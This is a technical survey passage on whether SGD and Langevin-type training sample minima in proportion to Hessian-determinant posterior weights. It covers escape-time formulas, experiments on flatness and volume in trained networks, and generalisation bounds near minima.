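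### Langevin dynamics

Langevin diffusion is a continuous random motion that drifts down the slope of the loss while Gaussian noise pushes it around:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2/β) dB

B is Brownian motion, whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t in each direction. With one parameter it is easy to check that the Gibbs posterior is stationary. The drift carries probability along at a rate of −L′p, where p is the density, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of −p′/β. If p is proportional to exp(−βL), then p′ = −βL′p and the two flows cancel everywhere. (To include a prior, replace L with L − ln(prior)/β.)

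SGLD replaces the continuous motion with steps of size η, the learning rate, and the exact gradient with an estimate g from a small batch of examples:

w_new = w − ηg + √(2η/β) ξ

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. Both replacements introduce errors. Near a minimum with curvature h, the finite step size changes the variance from 1/(βh) to 1/(βh(1 − ηh/2)). With h = 100, a learning rate of 0.01 doubles the variance, and at 0.02 the steps no longer settle down at all.

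The batches also add noise. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² in each direction, a batch of S examples adds variance η²σ²/S per step, while the deliberate noise adds 2η/β. For β = 1,000, σ = 1 and S = 10, the batch variance is half the deliberate variance at η = 0.01, but only 0.5% of it at η = 0.0001.

### How long equilibrium takes

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the 2-Wasserstein distance between SGLD after k steps and the Gibbs posterior. For batches of S examples, the bound has the form

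(a/S^(1/4) + b η^(1/4)) · kη + c · exp(−kη/T)

where a, b, c and T depend on the problem but not on k or η. The last term falls as the diffusion forgets its starting point. The other term grows, because the errors from steps and batches accumulate. To make the whole bound small, one first picks a long enough training time kη and then a small enough η and large enough S. The main assumptions are that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the loss slopes upwards far from the origin, which weight decay can ensure.

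A small distance guarantees that each minimum gets roughly the correct share of the probability. If two minima are 10 apart, putting even 1% of the probability at the wrong one gives a distance of 10 × √0.01 = 1. But the theorem guarantees a small distance only when η is very small, at most (ε/ln(1/ε))⁴, where ε sets the accuracy. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.0000036, and Raginsky and colleagues suggest a batch size of at least 1/η, or about 280,000 examples, which is more than five times the CIFAR-10 training set. These conditions are sufficient, and SGLD may work well without them.

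The larger problem is T, the time the diffusion takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Without further assumptions about the loss, Raginsky and colleagues can only bound T by a quantity that grows exponentially with β + d, and they call this estimate very conservative. T does grow exponentially with β whenever there are several local minima, but it may not grow exponentially with d. Kuzborskij and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence on d can be removed. Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat e^d as the actual training time, but an upper bound cannot establish that training takes that long.

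Raginsky and colleagues also consider smoothing the loss, which makes the bound independent of d. The smoothed posterior is the original one restricted to a ball of radius R, then blurred by a Gaussian of variance 1/(βγ), with γ adjustable. The reciprocal of the spectral gap, the main ingredient of T, is then at most exp(4βγR²)/(βγ). The exponential is small only if the blur is about as wide as the ball, and a blur that wide merges the minima. Smoothing therefore does not give a quick way to sample separate minima with the right weights, even though it leaves each minimum's mass unchanged.

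### Escape over a saddle

Exponential times arise because the diffusion has to climb out of one minimum to reach another. The cheapest route usually crosses a saddle, a point of zero slope where the loss falls along one direction and rises along all the others, like a mountain pass. For a flat prior, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the mean time to get from minimum A over the saddle to minimum B:

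τ(A→B) ≈ (2π/μ) · √(|det H_saddle| / det H_A) · exp(β(L_saddle − L_A))

Here −μ is the only negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle. The formula holds at low temperature if both the minimum and the saddle are nondegenerate. Dai and Zhu credit the proof to Anton Bovier and colleagues.

The determinants have a simple interpretation. At equilibrium, the mean escape time is the posterior mass around A divided by the rate at which probability flows over the pass. The mass is M_A from the earlier derivation, which contains det(H_A)^(−1/2). The flow depends only on the saddle, and at equilibrium it is the same in both directions. Dividing the two escape times therefore cancels everything about the saddle:

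τ(A→B) / τ(B→A) = M_A / M_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp(β(L_B − L_A))

A long run spends time at each minimum in proportion to how long it takes to leave that minimum. For equally deep minima, these proportions are the determinant weights.

For example, take two minima with curvatures 1 and 100, separated by a barrier of height 0.1 with curvature −1 at the top.

| β | Mean time to leave the flat minimum | Mean time to leave the sharp minimum | SGLD steps to leave the flat minimum, η = 0.001 |
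|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 930 | 93 | 930,000 |
| 100 | 138,000 | 13,800 | 140 million |
| 200 | 3 billion | 300 million | 3 trillion |

The ratio is 10 to 1 in every row, which matches the determinant weights. But the weights are accurate only when β is large, and a large β also makes the crossings rare. In the Bayesian case with n = 50,000, even a barrier of 0.001 multiplies the escape time by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

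### Runs that stop early

A run that ends before many crossings have taken place mostly reflects where it began. With two minima, the probability of being at either one approaches its equilibrium value exponentially, at a rate equal to the sum of the two escape rates. For β = 100 in the table above, the share of runs at the flat minimum is as follows:

| Steps | Runs that start at the sharp minimum | Runs that start at the flat minimum |
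|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7% | 99% |
| 10 million | 50% | 95% |
| 100 million | 91% | 91% |

One practical test is to start two groups of runs at different minima and compare the proportions that end at each minimum. If the proportions differ between the groups, the runs were too short to measure the weights. Matching proportions are weaker evidence that the runs were long enough, because both groups may have missed a third minimum behind a higher barrier.

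Training normally starts from a random point and first descends to whichever minimum lies downhill, so the share of runs that initially reach each minimum depends on how much of the initial distribution lies in its basin of attraction. A basin can be large even if the region of low loss at its bottom is tiny.

The barriers around A determine which minimum a run reaches next. The rate of escape from A over a saddle is proportional to μ · |det H_saddle|^(−1/2) · exp(−β L_saddle), so it does not depend on the curvature of the minimum on the other side. Suppose two saddles around A have heights of 0.10 and 0.12 and are otherwise alike. At β = 100, 88% of runs leave over the lower saddle, even if the minimum behind the higher one has a hundred times the determinant weight.

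### SGD with constant isotropic noise

SGD has no deliberate noise, only the noise from its batches. One step is

w_new = w − η∇L(w) + (η/√S) ε

where ε has mean zero and covariance C, the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The isotropic noise that Jastrzębski and colleagues assume means that C = σ²I at every point. The noise variance per step is then η²σ²/S, and setting this equal to SGLD's 2η/β gives the inverse temperature mentioned earlier:

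β = 2S/(ησ²)

If the steps are small enough for a diffusion to approximate them, the ratio M_A / M_B becomes

P(A)/P(B) = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp[2S(L_B − L_A)/(ησ²)]

Dai and Zhu obtain the same constant. The ratio contains no prior. The distribution of initial parameters affects only the early part of the run, and weight decay enters through the loss.

For tied minima the exponential is 1, so the ratio does not depend on the learning rate or the batch size. Dai and Zhu point out that this is a problem for explaining the observation by Nitish Keskar and colleagues that training with large batches tends to end at sharp minima. Dai and Zhu instead explain it by the escape time. A tenfold larger batch multiplies the exponent in the escape time by ten, so a run that happens to enter a sharp minimum gets stuck there.

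#### What the experiments measured

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size tended to have better validation accuracy and a Hessian with a smaller top eigenvalue and a smaller Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

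On CIFAR-10, multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by five left the learning curves nearly unchanged. The curves stopped matching when both were scaled up too far, and this happened at a smaller factor with less training data. Varying the noise in cycles, by alternating between small and large batches, gave a top eigenvalue of 9.0 and a test accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 19.5 and 88.2% for a constant schedule.

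These results show that the ratio η/S matters, but they do not test the determinant formula, because nobody measured a determinant. The Hessians (4, 0; 0, 4) and (16, 0; 0, 1) both have determinant 16, yet their Frobenius norms are 5.7 and 16.0. The networks also trained for only 300 epochs (passes through the data), and nothing indicates that they had reached equilibrium. If they had, and the minima had nearly equal losses, the formula would predict almost no effect of η/S.

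Dai and Zhu ran a similar experiment on MNIST, with ten runs of 180 epochs at each of three settings. The two settings with the same η/S produced similar Frobenius norms. The norm fell over time at every setting, and fell more slowly at the lowest ratio, which Dai and Zhu interpret as slow convergence towards flatter minima. A simpler explanation is that growing weights reduce the curvature, as with the linear classifier on separable data, so the norm can fall without the run changing minima. The lowest ratio also ended with the lowest test loss, the opposite of what one would expect if flatter solutions generalised better.

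### The shape of real gradient noise

In a network with more parameters than training examples, minibatch gradient noise cannot be isotropic. With n examples, the noise is a linear combination of the n single-example gradients, each with their mean subtracted, so it covers at most n − 1 independent directions. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, at least 999,001 directions get no noise.

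For log-loss, C should resemble the Hessian near a minimum. The mean gradient there is almost zero, so C is approximately the empirical Fisher matrix, which approximates the Hessian when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) compared the entries of C and the Hessian for a trained three-layer network on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999.

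Luo and Wang found a poorer match between C and the Hessian, H. They trained ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. With a KL-divergence loss, the trace of H was between 2.4 and 11.8 times that of C, and the discrepancy tended to grow with the learning rate. The average loss around a minimum exceeds the minimum by about η/(4S) times the trace of C, so using H instead would overestimate the excess by the same factors. With log-loss the two traces generally agreed. The two losses are identical when each image has one correct label, so the discrepancy may come from how Luo and Wang calculated the traces. They tested whether C equals H and did not test the formula for isotropic noise.

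The resemblance also depends on the loss. Under squared error, the empirical Fisher matrix and C both vanish at a perfect fit, so SGD stays where it is.

#### Escape under Hessian-shaped noise

Noise proportional to the Hessian changes the distribution even within one minimum. Along a direction with curvature h and noise variance c, SGD with learning rate η and batch size S settles into a Gaussian with variance ηc/(2Sh). If c is constant, the distribution is narrower along steep directions, as in the Gibbs posterior. If c = h, the variance is η/(2S) in every direction, so the distribution is round even in an elongated valley, because steep directions in effect have a higher temperature.

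Xie and colleagues calculate what this does to escape times. For SGD with C = H they obtain

τ ≈ (2π/μ) · exp[(2S ΔL/η) · (q/h + (1 − q)/μ)]

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, μ is the size of the negative curvature at the saddle, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The determinants have disappeared. Only the curvature along the way out matters, and it now appears in the exponent.

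As an example, take two equally deep minima with curvatures 1 and 4, a barrier of 0.01, μ = 1, q = ½ and η = 0.01. Xie and colleagues show that each minimum's long-run share is proportional to its escape time, which gives the following odds:

| Batch size | Odds for the flatter minimum, isotropic noise | Odds for the flatter minimum, Hessian-shaped noise | Steps to leave the sharper minimum, Hessian-shaped noise |
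|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 43 to 1 | 330,000 |
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 1,800 to 1 | 170 million |
| 20 | 2 to 1 | 3.3 million to 1 | 45 trillion |

Larger batches make the flatter minimum more probable at equilibrium, but they also make a run that starts at the sharper minimum much less likely to ever leave it. If this theory is right, the sharp minima that people find with large batches are a sign that training stopped before equilibrium.

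According to Xie and colleagues, SGD hardly moves along the many nearly flat directions that dominate the determinant, and it selects between minima mainly in the small subspace of large eigenvalues. Two minima with equal determinants can therefore have very different shares if the route out of one is steeper.

#### How well the escape formulas have been tested

Xie and colleagues timed escapes from minima of a ten-dimensional test function and of small networks on four datasets, repeating each simulation 100 times. They varied the sharpness by rescaling the parameters, which multiplied the whole Hessian by a factor k. As the theory predicts, the logarithm of SGD's escape time was close to linear in 1/k, in the batch size and in 1/η, with correlations above 0.99 on the test function. With added isotropic noise, the escape rate was instead proportional to k.

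The isotropic result supports the Eyring–Kramers formula but is a weak test of its determinants. Rescaling all the parameters multiplies the determinants at the minimum and at the saddle by the same power of k, so their ratio stays fixed. The proportionality to k therefore comes entirely from μ. Testing the determinants would require changing the curvature only at the minimum.

Adam, the most common alternative to SGD, divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. This changes both the drift and the noise, so neither escape formula applies to it directly. Xie and colleagues cite their own follow-up work as proof that SGD favours flat minima significantly more than Adam does.

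### The long-run distribution of SGD itself

The work from 2017 to 2020 replaced SGD with a continuous diffusion. For small η the diffusion stays close to SGD over any fixed length of time, but the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially as η shrinks, so the replacement is hard to justify over long periods. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* by analysing the discrete steps.

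Every path between two points has an action, a number that is larger when the noise is less likely to produce that path. Following the gradient downhill has zero action. With isotropic Gaussian noise of variance σ² per step, climbing a height Δ has an action of at least 2Δ/σ². Each minimum has an energy E, which is the lowest total action of routes that lead to it from all the other critical points, and its long-run probability is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η).

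With two minima, the energy of A is the cost of climbing out of B, and vice versa. Under isotropic Gaussian noise, the difference in energy is therefore 2(L_A − L_B)/σ², since the height of the saddle cancels. This agrees with the Gibbs distribution from the diffusion argument. (The batch size is missing because σ² now describes the noise of the whole batch.)

With other kinds of noise, the minimum with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss. Azizian and colleagues examine noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the Hessian, as earlier experiments had found in deep networks. A minimum's advantage over the others then grows with the reciprocals of its Hessian eigenvalues, but only logarithmically with its depth. A flat minimum can therefore dominate a deeper, sharper one even as η goes to zero, which cannot happen under the Gibbs posterior.

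The theorem is too coarse to confirm or refute the determinant weights. It determines η times the log odds to within an error ε, so the odds are uncertain by a factor of exp(ε/η). With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this factor is about 22,000. A determinant ratio adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so its contribution to η times the log odds vanishes as η goes to zero.

Azizian and colleagues illustrate their theory with Himmelblau's function, a standard test surface with two parameters:

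(x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)²

Himmelblau's function has four minima, all with value zero. Under isotropic Gaussian noise they have the same energy, so the theorem does not rank them. The Hessian determinant at each minimum is 4(4xy − 1)², which gives determinant weights of about 34%, 28%, 22% and 16%.

The theorem also requires noise in every direction at every point. Batch noise alone cannot provide this in a network with more parameters than examples. The theorem does not cover learning rates that decrease to zero, which many training schedules use. Training with such a schedule eventually settles at one set of critical points, and which one depends on where it started. Azizian and colleagues knew of no result that quantifies the long-run distribution in this case.

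In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove matching upper and lower bounds on how long SGD takes to reach a global minimum from a given starting point. The dominant factor in these bounds is the hardest set of obstacles that the run may have to overcome. The time depends on the starting point, the shape of the whole landscape and the statistics of the noise, so the Hessians at the minima are not enough to predict where a run of limited length will end.

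## Testing the weights on trained networks

Few experiments on neural networks have tested the determinant weights directly. Most compare the solutions that training finds with some measure of volume or flatness, and discussions of the results often mix three claims:

- The volume claim is that training usually ends in regions that hold a large share of all the parameter settings that fit the data.
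- The proportionality claim is that training ends in each region with a frequency proportional to the region's posterior mass.
- The determinant claim is that the Hessian determinant at a minimum, combined with the prior density there, measures that mass.

Suppose two regions hold 90% and 10% of the mass. If every run ends in the larger one, the volume claim is true and the proportionality claim is false. If 90% of runs end there, the proportionality claim is true, but the determinant claim could still be false, for example if the region is a surface of degenerate minima. The determinant claim does not involve training, so sampling alone could test it.

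### Sampling networks at random

One way to test the volume claim is to draw parameters at random until they fit the training data, then measure the resulting network's test accuracy. If such networks did as well as those trained by SGD, SGD would not have to favor good solutions, because most solutions would be good. If they did much worse, SGD must be finding unusual solutions that fill little of the volume.

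Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran this test, which they call "guess and check", in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Chiang describes the set-up in slides about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*. They used LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they made each guess by drawing every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1. The random networks that classified all the training images correctly had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD.

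However, this was true only among networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues calculated these losses after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Chiang acknowledges in the slides that SGD does much better when networks aren't grouped by loss, because most of the random solutions have higher losses. That weakens the case for the volume claim, which concerns typical solutions. The grouped comparison is more relevant to a posterior that favours low loss.

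Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem: starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large and produce large outputs, so the loss is almost flat as soon as SGD classifies the training images correctly. SGD then practically stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of the images. Using 16 images of zeros and sevens, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by random sampling. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The random networks did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalise as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume.

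The architecture also affects the comparison. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, and adding layers hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, random solutions generalise worse with more width but better with more depth. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' results still hold with a squared-error loss, but not when the network is replaced with an "unbiased learner" that lacks the usual preference for simple functions.

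#### Larger training sets

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random labels would all be correct for 32 images from two classes about once in 4 billion tries, and for 600 images from ten classes once in 10^600. Random networks do somewhat better than random labels, but still succeed far too rarely for the method to be practical.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting states. It takes random steps between parameter settings and keeps a penalty for each combination of training and test accuracy, which rises with every visit. Once the visits are spread evenly, the penalties show how many settings have each combination. They used these counts to find the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly. A setting drawn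 at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value.

The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and the longest calculation took 645 hours. These are the test accuracies for the smallest of the three architectures:

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
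| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found that the most common solutions generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already reported very high test accuracy for the most common solutions of a small network on a toy spiral dataset.

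The evidence for a steady trend is mixed. Between 30 and 300 images, the gap shrank for every architecture on both datasets. Between 300 and 600, SGD's advantage grew in three of the six cases, but only by about one percentage point, less than the spread between runs. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods improve. In the MNIST rows of the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. A network whose weights can only be 1 or −1 has no Hessian, so these experiments cannot test the determinant claim.

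#### Why random solutions can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions generalise if there is enough data and a simple enough explanation for it. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with parameters drawn uniformly from all the settings within fixed limits that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most of order

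w · d · W · D / n

ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, this is 300,000/n, although the large network has about nine million weights between its hidden layers. The theorem also has a version that allows some of the training labels to be wrong.

The bound is small because so many weight settings of a large network reproduce the small one that they far outweigh the settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. The theorem does not show which of these settings SGD finds. This kind of redundancy also tends to make minima degenerate. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The volume claim can therefore hold in networks where the determinant formula does not apply.

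### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the proportionality claim by training the same network up to a million times. They treated two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images. With two possible labels per image, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. Mingard and colleagues counted how often SGD found each function, then estimated the function's posterior probability with a Gaussian process, a model that matches the Bayesian network exactly at infinite width. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.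 The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Experiments with other optimisers, convolutional networks and a recurrent network trained on film reviews also showed strong correlations between the two probabilities, although some were weaker.

This is the best evidence for the proportionality claim, but the many matching functions make it look stronger than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are almost independent. Suppose a network misclassifies one image in 30% of runs and another in 20%, and always gets the rest right. If the errors are independent, the four possible functions have frequencies of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. Two methods with the same error rate on each image would then also match on the frequency of every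 function. Much of the match could therefore arise because SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on each image.

The agreement was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both training and posterior sampling accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% for the posterior. The optimiser's settings also mattered. With Adam and log-loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

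Mingard and colleagues suggest that posterior mass predicts the outcome when it varies over many orders of magnitude, because functions with far more mass probably also have far larger basins of attraction. Smaller differences in mass may have little effect compared with the optimiser. They stopped most runs as soon as the network fitted the training data, so the agreement does not show that the long-run distribution of SGD is the Gibbs posterior. It also does not test the determinant claim, because they calculated no Hessians and the mass of a function here includes every parameter setting that gives the same 100 labels.

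### Comparing curvature with mass

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, compared Hessians at minima that generalise well and badly. Ordinary training hardly ever found bad minima, so they made some by adding an "attack set" of wrongly labelled images to the training data. The network still classified the 512 correctly labelled images almost perfectly, but its test accuracy fell. In a convolutional network with 3,781 parameters, the sum of the logarithms of the largest Hessian eigenvalues (50 of them, according to Mingard and colleagues) was much higher at the bad minima. They found a similar pattern in a network with about half a million parameters, where they used the Hessian's Frobenius norm because the eigenvalues would have taken too long to compute.

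Wu and colleagues concluded that good minima have vastly larger basins of attraction, which would explain why SGD finds them. But they inferred the size of each basin from the curvature at its minimum, without measuring any basins or posterior masses, so their evidence for the volume claim assumes something close to the determinant claim. They also used only fifty of the 3,781 eigenvalues, which leaves out the flattest directions, and those can dominate the determinant. They report that their measure could hardly distinguish between minima with similar test accuracy, so it is of little use for comparing the minima that ordinary training finds.

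Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, came closer to comparing curvature with probability mass. They used a small network with seven binary inputs, which allow only 128 input combinations, and estimated the prior probability of each function from 100 million random parameter settings. For the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, this probability correlated fairly well with flatness. However, they measured flatness by how little the loss can rise within a small box around the solution. This measure depends mainly on the steepest directions, and they did not calculate the Hessian determinant.

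They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using attack sets to vary the test accuracy and a Gaussian process to estimate each function's prior probability. This probability predicted test accuracy better than flatness did. When they replaced SGD with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, the correlation between flatness and accuracy broke down in the smaller networks, but the correlation between prior probability and accuracy held.

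In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept training a network for 1,000 epochs after it first fitted all its training images. The function and its prior probability stayed the same, but the solution became flatter as the log-loss continued to fall. When they rescaled the layers partway through, as in Dinh and colleagues' objection, the sharpness jumped and then quickly returned to a typical value. Local curvature can therefore change a great deal while the function's total prior probability stays fixed. This also affects Wu and colleagues' comparison, because two networks with the same training accuracy may have different losses and so different curvatures.

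#### Sharper solutions that generalise better

In *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020), weight decay made solutions sharper and better at generalising. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the curvature keeps shrinking, as in the earlier separable-data example. In a linear classifier on MNIST, the strongest weight decay raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8 and the validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1%. In a residual network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the largest eigenvalue almost thirtyfold and the accuracy by more than five percentage points.

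Granziol also compared SGD with Gadam, a variant of Adam that averages the weights over many steps. On CIFAR-100, Gadam's solution generalised better although its largest eigenvalue was almost 40 times higher.

These results are strong evidence against judging how well a network generalises by its Hessian's largest eigenvalue, trace or Frobenius norm. They do not refute the determinant claim, which concerns mass rather than generalisation. Granziol did not calculate determinants, and the solutions were not competing minima of one posterior, because changing the weight decay changes either the loss or the prior. The earlier experiments on learning rate and batch size did not measure determinants either.

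None of the studies in this section trained transformers. Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes for a small language model, but their estimates are lower bounds and do not show how often training would find each solution.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test should start with a network small enough for researchers to list its minima. This is feasible, since Ballard and colleagues found 162 minima in a network with three hidden units. The minima should be nondegenerate, and to test the determinants without interference from depth, their losses should differ by much less than 1/β. The researchers would then:

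1. Group the symmetric copies of each minimum and calculate the determinant weights from exact Hessians.
2. Measure the posterior mass around each minimum separately, by sampling.
3. Train the network many times from independent random starting points, and count the runs that end at each minimum.
4. Repeat the training from different minima to check that the runs were long enough.

Comparing the determinant weights with the sampled masses would test the determinant claim, and comparing the sampled masses with the counts would test the proportionality claim.

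The test should also use minima for which rival explanations make different predictions. For example, suppose two minima have the Hessians (16, 0; 0, 1) and (5, 0; 0, 5). Under a flat prior, the determinant weights are 55.6% and 44.4%, whereas a rule favouring the minimum with the smaller top eigenvalue would favour the second. With 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of each share is 1.6 percentage points, so the two predictions would be easy to distinguish.

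The distribution of starting points might also explain which minima SGD reaches. Running gradient descent without noise from the same starting points would show how many of them lie in each basin of attraction. If those counts predicted the results of SGD as well as the posterior masses did, the agreement with the masses might be a coincidence.

Changing the batch size would also help distinguish Hessian-shaped noise from isotropic noise, because it should alter the long-run shares of minima with equal loss only if the noise is Hessian-shaped. SGLD could be run alongside SGD as a control. If SGLD reproduced the predicted masses and SGD did not, even in long runs, SGD's noise would be the likely cause.

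Listing all the minima of a transformer's loss is not feasible, and many of them are probably degenerate. A test on transformers could instead use a small task with a few recognisable solutions, estimate the mass of each by sampling, and count how often independent training runs reach it.

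## Using the weights in generalisation analysis

The determinant weights describe how often a Gibbs learner ends near each minimum, but not how well it then does on new data. Calculating the learner's average risk therefore requires the population risk at each minimum as well as the weights. Suppose two minima with equal training loss have weights of 10/11 and 1/11 and population risks of 0.05 and 0.02. The average risk is then about 0.047, and the flatter, more probable minimum has the higher risk.

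### The risk near one minimum

Kuzborskij and colleagues begin with a single minimum w* of the population risk plus weight decay of strength λ. They draw w from the learner's Gibbs posterior, on condition that it lands in the ellipsoid of radius r around w*, and bound how much its population risk exceeds the risk at w*. If the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, the average excess is at most

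tr(H(H + 2λI)⁻¹)/β + ε(r)/6 + ½√(βε(r)/3 + β²/(2n)) + β/(2n)

where H is the Hessian of the population risk at w*, tr is the trace, and ε(r) limits the error of the quadratic expansion, as before.

The first term comes from replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred at w* with covariance (β(H + 2λI))⁻¹. On average, the risk of a draw from this Gaussian exceeds the risk at w* by half of the first term, so the bound is loose by a factor of two in that term. The square root accounts for the error introduced by the replacement. It contains β²/(2n) because the learner's posterior depends on the training loss, while the Gaussian depends on the population risk. The last term bounds the generalisation error.

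The trace in the first term is the effective dimension, which equals the sum of λ_j/(λ_j + 2λ) over the eigenvalues λ_j of H. A direction contributes nearly 1 if its curvature is well above 2λ and nearly 0 if it is well below. For example, suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and 2λ = 0.01, with a curvature of 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 990. The ten directions contribute 9.9 in total and the other 990 contribute 9.8, so the effective dimension is 19.7.

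If the risk is exactly quadratic near w*, then ε(r) = 0, the best β for n = 50,000 is about 112, and the bound is 0.35. With 1,000 in place of 19.7, the bound would be about 2.5, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Even with 19.7, a bound of 0.1 would require almost 8 million examples, because the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Kuzborskij and colleagues note that n^(−1/2) is achievable for squared error and attribute their slower rate to the bound's generality. The bound also fails for the Bayesian posterior, since β = n makes the square root grow as √n.

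An earlier bound by Raginsky and colleagues depended on how long Langevin dynamics takes to mix. The new bound removes this dependence, because the risk of a posterior draw does not depend on the sampling method.

#### Does the bound favour flat minima?

With 2λ = 1, a minimum with curvature 1 has an effective dimension of 0.5 and one with curvature 100 has 0.99, so the first term favours the flatter one. As λ goes to zero, the effective dimension approaches the number of positive eigenvalues, which is 1 for both minima, so the advantage disappears. The average training loss near a minimum does not depend on its curvature for the same reason.

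The bound does not contain the determinant, and the effective dimension can rank minima differently from the determinant. The Hessians (16, 0; 0, 1) and (4, 0; 0, 4) both have determinant 16. With 2λ = 1, their effective dimensions are 1.44 and 1.6, so the first term of the bound is smaller for the first Hessian, although its top eigenvalue is larger.

The error ε(r) penalises flat minima because an ellipsoid that follows the curvature extends farther in flat directions. It is proportional to (r/√(λ_min + λ))³, where λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the Hessian changes equally fast at two minima and λ is negligible, ε(r) is 1,000 times larger at the one with λ_min = 1 than at the one with λ_min = 100.

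The formula for ε(r) also leaves out directions with zero curvature. The ellipsoid's half-length along these directions is r/√(2λ), which goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, so the paper's claim that the bound still works in that limit for a singular Hessian needs a further argument.

When flatness lowers the bound, it does so by reducing the extra risk from drawing a point near w* instead of w* itself. The risk at w* could be high or low at a minimum of any curvature.

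### Averaging over the minima

The global version compares the learner's average risk with the average risk of a randomly drawn minimum. Each minimum is drawn with probability equal to its share of the mass that the Gibbs distribution for the penalised population risk places inside the ellipsoids. Up to constant factors, the bound is the local bound averaged over these minima, plus the probability of landing outside every ellipsoid.

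The reference is therefore a typical minimum rather than the best one, so a learner could have a small global excess risk and still predict badly if the minima that the Gibbs distribution weights most heavily predict badly.

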